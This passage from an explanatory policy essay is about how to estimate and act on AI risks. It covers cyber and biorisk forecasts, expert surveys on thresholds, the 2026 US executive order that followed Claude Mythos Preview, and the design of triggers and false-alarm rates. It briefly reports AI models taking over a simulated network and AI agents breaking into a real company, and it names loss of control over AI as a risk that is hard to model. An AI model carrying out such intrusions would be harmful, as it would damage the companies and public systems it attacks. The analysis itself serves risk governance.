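The expected damage fell in the other two models, which cover ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. An official who saw only the final chart might wrongly conclude that AI had made espionage less dangerous.

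The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, which overstates the risk if safeguards work, and they do not account for defenders using AI to improve security. The numbers are also becoming outdated. The best AI model SaferAI considered had solved 55% of Cybench, and a little over a year later two models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. The estimates for the hypothetical AI are probably more relevant now, but they are also the most uncertain.

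### The risk of an epidemic

Large epidemics caused by people, unlike cybercrime, have almost no record from which to estimate a baseline. For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

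The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If these risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% with more capable AI. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the annual risk back down to 0.4%.

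Most respondents did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

o3's early result did not necessarily mean that the risk had already risen fivefold. An expert who expected this result only after 2030 may have imagined an AI that could also guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. If o3 could pass the test without being able to do that, passing was a weaker sign of danger than the expert had assumed. The early result was a good reason to ask the experts for new estimates rather than adopt 1.5% as the current risk.

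The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters again after Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI for novices. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have followed the group. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts.

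The forecasters also estimated that the risk of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. Experts in the first study had associated a fivefold increase in risk with capabilities such as a high score on a written test, even though practical success seems closer to the danger. The answers do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies may have had different respondents and starting points. But they suggest that such estimates depend heavily on how the question describes the AI.

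### False precision

Critics object that these models make guesses look like measurements. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes risk modelling for advanced AI as "nascent" compared with the practice in other safety-critical industries. Running a simulation 10,000 times shows precisely what the experts' guesses imply, but it adds no evidence that the guesses are right.

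A model can also omit routes to harm that nobody has imagined. If there are several independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one leads to harm is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Analysts can include an extra probability, called a leak term, for unknown routes to a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. If a model includes two routes, each with a probability of 0.1%, its total is about 0.2%. If an unknown route has a probability of 1%, the real total is about 1.2%, six times the model's estimate.

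Splitting a harm into many steps can make the risk estimate too low. People seldom say that a step is almost certain, and ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of only 11%. Attackers who fail at one step may also find a way around it that the model does not include.

SaferAI's method is also weak on extreme losses. The experts give ranges for average damage, and Murray and colleagues say that this probably understates the risk when a few rare events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling such events separately. The official's $100bn cyberattack is one such event, so SaferAI's models are of little direct help in deciding whether its probability is above 5%.

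### What explicit numbers make possible

Defenders of risk models reply that others can check a written estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that it is hard to disprove a warning that AI will "significantly" increase damage. But if a model predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly figures show no change, analysts know to review the model.

The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of 12 probabilities and sent all 12, with reasons, to a security expert, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, working in a field with a good deal of evidence. A false probability would be harder to spot for an event that has never happened.

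Breaking a forecast into steps can still make a disagreement about such an event easier to examine. The official could ask the specialist who gave the $100bn attack a 50% chance to divide it into four steps: a capable group tries, it breaks into a major cloud company, the defenders fail to contain the attack, and the losses reach $100bn. If the steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 84% for the total to be 50%. If the specialist gives each step a 50% chance, the total is about 6%. The specialist must then lower the estimate or describe other ways the attack could happen, which the official can ask security staff and insurers about.

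### Where the estimates can be trusted

The defence is convincing for common harms such as invoice fraud. Past losses provide a baseline that includes every route criminals have used, even those the analysts didn't think of, and analysts can test the model against new figures each year. A range of $18m to $36m is good enough to help a government decide how many investigators to hire.

The baseline risk of a large epidemic is itself a matter of judgement, and a year without such an epidemic would barely help to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. The estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards, provided that the experts' errors affect each option similarly. Reporting the risk itself in broad bands would be more honest. Murray and colleagues describe another research team's method that uses bands spanning whole orders of magnitude.

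The objection is strongest for loss of control over AI, because there is no baseline without AI and the routes nobody has imagined may matter more than the ones in the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a proposal to require firm guarantees from developers against outcomes that society should never accept, and to use probabilities for other risks. This avoids relying on a doubtful number, but developers cannot yet give such guarantees for the most capable systems. Until they can, a low probability from a risk model is only weak evidence that such a system is safe. Any plausible route to disaster found through modeling is still a good reason to investigate.

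## Linking evidence to decisions

Officials with a risk estimate still have to decide how high the risk must be before the government acts, and what it should then do. They should decide both before the results arrive, as with the standard of evidence, which also lets developers know what to expect. A threshold is a value of an indicator or risk estimate at which a further assessment or safeguard is due.

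### Computing power, capability and risk

Governments have mostly set thresholds on computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers know roughly how many operations they will need before training starts, outsiders can check the figure, and most small companies stay below the thresholds. But the link between computing power and danger weakens as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate). In three years, a model trained with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today, but it would fall below the American threshold.

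A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as taking over a defended network. It is more closely tied to harm than a threshold based on computing power, and it covers small models that turn out to be dangerous. However, testers need a trained model to apply it, and they may miss abilities that a more determined attacker would bring out.

Risk thresholds directly limit the probability and severity of harm. They take safeguards into account, so a very capable model could pass if its developer kept it under tight control. But they depend on the least reliable estimates. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the estimated increase in risk could differ tenfold depending on whether humans or simulated experts answered the questions. A developer that calculates its own risk also has a reason to choose low inputs.

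Regulators can use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards those models need. Risk estimates can help regulators decide how high a test score should be before those safeguards apply.

### What experts want from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about such schemes. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A public consultation between July and October drew comments from 45 participants, three of whom also answered the survey.

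Experts generally wanted several types of threshold. They supported thresholds on capability (an average of 1.13) and risk (1.07), but were close to neutral about thresholds on computing power (0.28). They agreed that computing power should not be the only basis for judging whether a system is unacceptably dangerous (1.20). Sectors differed most over using computing power to select systems for closer scrutiny. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against this (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). This may be because companies would bear much of the cost of that scrutiny. The size of the gap is uncertain, since only about a fifth of respondents came from the private sector.

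Respondents firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were mildly against governments doing so (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has passed a threshold (1.56).

The survey offers much less help with choosing a number. Experts gave similar, mild support to setting risk thresholds by relying on expert opinion (0.63), copying limits from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59), although these methods could produce very different limits. The average response was exactly zero on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be kept off the market, mainly because experts distrust current risk estimates. The survey also never asked whether thresholds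 are a good idea, which some respondents doubted. Schuett and colleagues accept that the survey may have implied that they are.

### Why agreement does not rank options

Surveys about safety measures tend to find that experts support nearly all of them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) describes an early example. GovAI invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. On average, they agreed with each of the 50 statements about what leading developers should do, and only 4.5% of their ratings expressed disagreement. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per statement. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, since it is easier to support "third-party model audits" than a particular audit with a price and a deadline.

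*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, conducted partly to inform the European Union's code of practice. The experts judged whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% thought that sharing incident reports and security information would be effective. For outside audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible.

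These experts assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. Their answers therefore describe how each measure would work under favorable conditions. Only 7.9% of them worked in industry, where people are more likely to know what the measures would cost.

An invented example shows why cost matters. Suppose a regulator has 100 inspectors and is considering four measures.

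| Measure | Inspectors needed | Expected yearly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for all advanced models | 100 | $120m |
| Security tests before release | 60 | $90m |
| Whistleblower office | 20 | $40m |
| Incident reporting | 10 | $30m |

All four measures work, so experts could truthfully agree with each one. If asked which is most effective, they would choose licences. But licences would occupy every inspector, while the other three measures together would need only 90 inspectors and would prevent $160m of losses, provided their effects can be added together.

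Surveys can bring out such differences by forcing respondents to give something up. Uuk and colleagues partly did this by asking each expert to choose a preferred combination of ten measures from a list of 27. The three leading measures each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations, but 40% is only slightly above the 37% expected if experts had chosen at random. Cheap and expensive measures also count equally under a limit on the number of measures. It would be better to ask experts how they would divide 100 imaginary inspectors among the measures.

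Organisers can also run a discrete choice experiment, which asks respondents to choose between packages that differ in protection, cost and delay. Suppose one package includes a security test that delays release by two months, and the other has neither the test nor the delay. If respondents split evenly, the typical respondent thinks the test is worth a delay of about two months. Experts may not know the costs, so organisers should supply estimates or ask industry for them. How much delay to accept for a given amount of safety is partly a question of values, so officials could put the same choices to the public.

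### What evidence did in actual policy

The best sign that a study influenced a rule is an official who explains on the record how the evidence changed the decision, or a draft that changed in a way that matches the evidence. A rule that follows a study may not have resulted from it, and influence is less likely if the government had planned the rule before the study came out.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a survey influenced a policy. Independent experts finished drafting the code, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, in July 2025. It covers incident reporting, outside evaluation and risk assessment before release, the three measures that Uuk's experts liked best. But the Act already required companies to assess risks and report serious incidents, so the code would have covered these two anyway.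 The drafters had more freedom over outside evaluation, but many other people had asked for it too. The survey also came out on the same day as the code's first draft, 14 November 2024. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the survey and the code, though Uuk and colleagues state that the survey began before his role in the code and was unrelated to it.

The evidence more plausibly reached the code through Yoshua Bengio, who chaired both the *International AI Safety Report* and one of the code's drafting groups. He knew the evidence, but that does not show which clauses it changed. The code's approach to thresholds went against what most experts wanted in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Companies that sign the code define their own risk levels, based at least partly on capabilities, although the EU's AI Office can question their choices.

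In California the influence is better documented. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The next month Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding a smaller bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations. He added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed the bill in September. But SB 53 already protected whistleblowers before the researchers released a draft, so those protections can't have come from their report. SB 1047 had also included versions of the duties he added. The report may therefore have influenced SB 53 more by showing what the governor would accept than by supplying new ideas.

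### The Mythos order

The clearest recent case of test results affecting national policy began in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

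The order never mentions Mythos, but officials linked the two on the record. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a 6 May interview in which the White House adviser Kevin Hassett described plans for an order covering models that could create vulnerabilities and said, "Mythos is the first." E&E News also reports, citing unnamed officials, that Bessent was unhappy with how slowly the administration was responding to the model.

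Some measures that followed Mythos were already planned before it. In early May Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models, examine their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* notes that this fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites one source as saying that a separate plan, for the Pentagon to test AI used by government bodies, also predated Mythos. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Mythos led officials to speed up existing work on AI policy, which is probably the fairest description of its effect.

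The findings probably also influenced the order's subject, since its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. They did not produce a strict rule. In May Hassett had spoken of releasing models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", but the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set the period of early access at 90 days. Alarming evidence can persuade a government to act quickly, but how strictly it regulates also depends on its politics.

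### Designing a trigger

A trigger ties a threshold to a response. The table compares the arrangements in the 2026 order with a hypothetical trigger for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks.

| Part | Invented trigger | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Runs in which the model takes over a simulated network that a human security team is defending | Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities |
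| Value | At least three of ten runs | Classified |
| Who measures | The national AI institute, with a second laboratory checking the result | Government agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Who decides | The head of the cyber security agency | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Response | Only approved defenders may use the model for 60 days, while the developer adds safeguards | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access |
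| Deadline | Results within 14 days and a decision within seven more | None for individual models |
| Review date | Every six months | None |

The threshold should allow for luck. If it is set at three successes in ten attempts, a model with a long-run success rate of 10% would still reach it about 7% of the time, while a model with a 50% rate would reach it about 95% of the time. A threshold of one success would catch nearly every strong model, but it would also catch the 10% model 65% of the time.

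Evaluators should not depend on the people whose work they check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the US order for giving the NSA's director authority over both the standard and which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations, since they do not rely on AI developers for money. This would take extra time, but several of the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

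Governments have some reason to keep their tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and attackers might learn from its tasks. But a government can keep the tasks secret and still publish what type of ability it is testing, who makes the decision and what happens next.

A deadline should have a default outcome, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a difficult decision is to delay it. In the example, the restriction should start automatically if the head of the agency has not decided within seven days. The agency should be able to lift the restriction early if it publishes its reasons. Regular reviews are also necessary so that the institute can replace outdated or saturated tests. California's SB 53 provides for a similar review by requiring the state's technology department, from 2027, to recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of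 covered models and developers.

### False alarms

Even a good test is often wrong when the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5% of new models would be dangerous without extra safeguards. A test correctly flags 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are therefore correct. In general, if b is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of these that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is correct is

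s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

With the same test, only 8% of alarms would be correct if 1% of models were dangerous, and 69% would be if 20% were.

It can be sensible to act on an alarm that is probably false. Suppose extra safeguards cost $20m per model and would prevent $100m of expected damage if the model is dangerous. Without a test, the chance that a model is dangerous is 5%, so the safeguards are worth $5m and the regulator should not require them for every model. After an alarm, the chance rises to 32% and the safeguards are worth $32m, which is more than they cost. After a clear result, the chance falls to about 0.6% and the safeguards are worth $0.6m. The test is useful even though two alarms in three are false, because an alarm changes the regulator's decision.

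The same alarm would not justify a response that cost $50m. The regulator could run a second test before responding. If that test was equally accurate and its errors were independent, two alarms in a row would be correct 81% of the time. But two tests built from similar tasks are likely to be wrong in the same cases, so the second would add less information.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more dangerous models. A stricter version might, for example, flag 60% of dangerous models and only 2% of safe ones.

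| For 1,000 models | Original test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Safe models flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 61% |
| Cost of safeguards | $2.8bn | $0.98bn |
| Damage prevented | $4.5bn | $3bn |
| Net gain | $1.7bn | $2bn |

The stricter test does slightly better here, but the original test would be better if a dangerous model would do more than about $121m of damage. A regulator should therefore accept many false alarms when the possible harm is very severe, as long as the response is cheap and temporary.

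Nobody knows what share of real AI models are dangerous, and developers release too few of the most capable ones to measure a test's error rates well. False alarms are also hard to recognise, because if a developer adds safeguards after an alarm and no harm follows, either the safeguards worked or the model was harmless. A regulator should therefore publish its expected rate of false alarms in advance. Otherwise, after a few alarms with no visible harm, politicians may conclude that the test is useless and stop responding to it.

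### Triggers that were weakened

Companies and governments can also weaken a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

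Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk. The argument is reasonable, since one company's pause does little good if its rivals soon release equally dangerous models. But Anthropic gains commercially from continuing, and it judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. Under the new policy, a pause is least likely when the race is closest, which is also when developers face the most pressure to neglect safeguards.

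Experts were already divided about pauses before the change. In the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents tended to agree that companies should pause if a model passed a capability threshold and they could not make it safe enough (0.83). But the statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development was among the most disputed in the survey. A law that required every major developer in a country to pause under the same conditions would answer Anthropic's objection within that country, but not the worry about foreign rivals.

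Governments have also abandoned triggers. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results. Axios pointed out that his administration was considering similar ideas 16 months later.

If a trigger is secret, the public can't tell whether officials are ignoring it. The administration finished its framework for early access on time in August 2026, but the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The unclassified parts were still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders couldn't tell if a developer released a model above the threshold without offering early access.

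Commitments with public deadlines are easier to check. Six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Journalists can ask on those dates whether the companies have done so. CNA's article mentions no penalty for missing either deadline.

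### A one-page brief

The official considering the security test now has to present the evidence to a minister. A good brief fits on one page and separates experts' beliefs, observations and the risk estimate. It also shows how bad a mistake in either direction would be. In the example below, the costs, damage, decision dates and experts' probabilities are invented, but the test result and past attacks are real. The example covers the version of the rule that costs $0.1bn a year and that the government can repeal at any time.

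| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should developers have to pass a security test before releasing their most capable models? The minister must decide by 31 January 2027. |
| Harm | A single cyberattack that does at least $100bn of damage in this country by the end of 2036, in which AI found or exploited the weaknesses used. |
| Cost and effect | The rule costs $0.1bn a year and should remove 20% of the expected loss. It is worthwhile if the probability of an attack over ten years is above 5%. |
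| What experts believe | Five specialists answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.6%, the median 2% and the geometric mean of odds 2.9%. The highest answer rests on banks and hospitals sharing a few cloud companies. |
| What has been observed | In a test published in December 2026, two AI models took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, but nobody was defending it. In July, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10bn of damage worldwide. |
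| Risk estimate | Roughly 2% to 13% over ten years. The evidence does not show which side of 5% is right. |
| If we are wrong | If the probability is 2.9%, a year of the rule brings an expected net loss of $42m. If it is 12.6%, a year without the rule forgoes an expected net gain of $152m. |
| Who pays | Developers and their customers pay for the tests. Banks, hospitals and the public would suffer most of the damage from an attack. |
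| Recommendation | Adopt the rule for one year. This is justified if the minister thinks there is at least a 22% chance that the higher figure is right and the lower one wrong. |
| What to find out | Ask cloud companies and banks whether one failure could cost $100bn. Repeat the network test against a human security team. |
| Trigger | If a model wins at least three of ten runs against that team, only approved defenders may use it for 60 days while its developer adds safeguards. |
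| Review | The rule ends on 31 January 2028 unless the minister renews it and publishes the reasons. |
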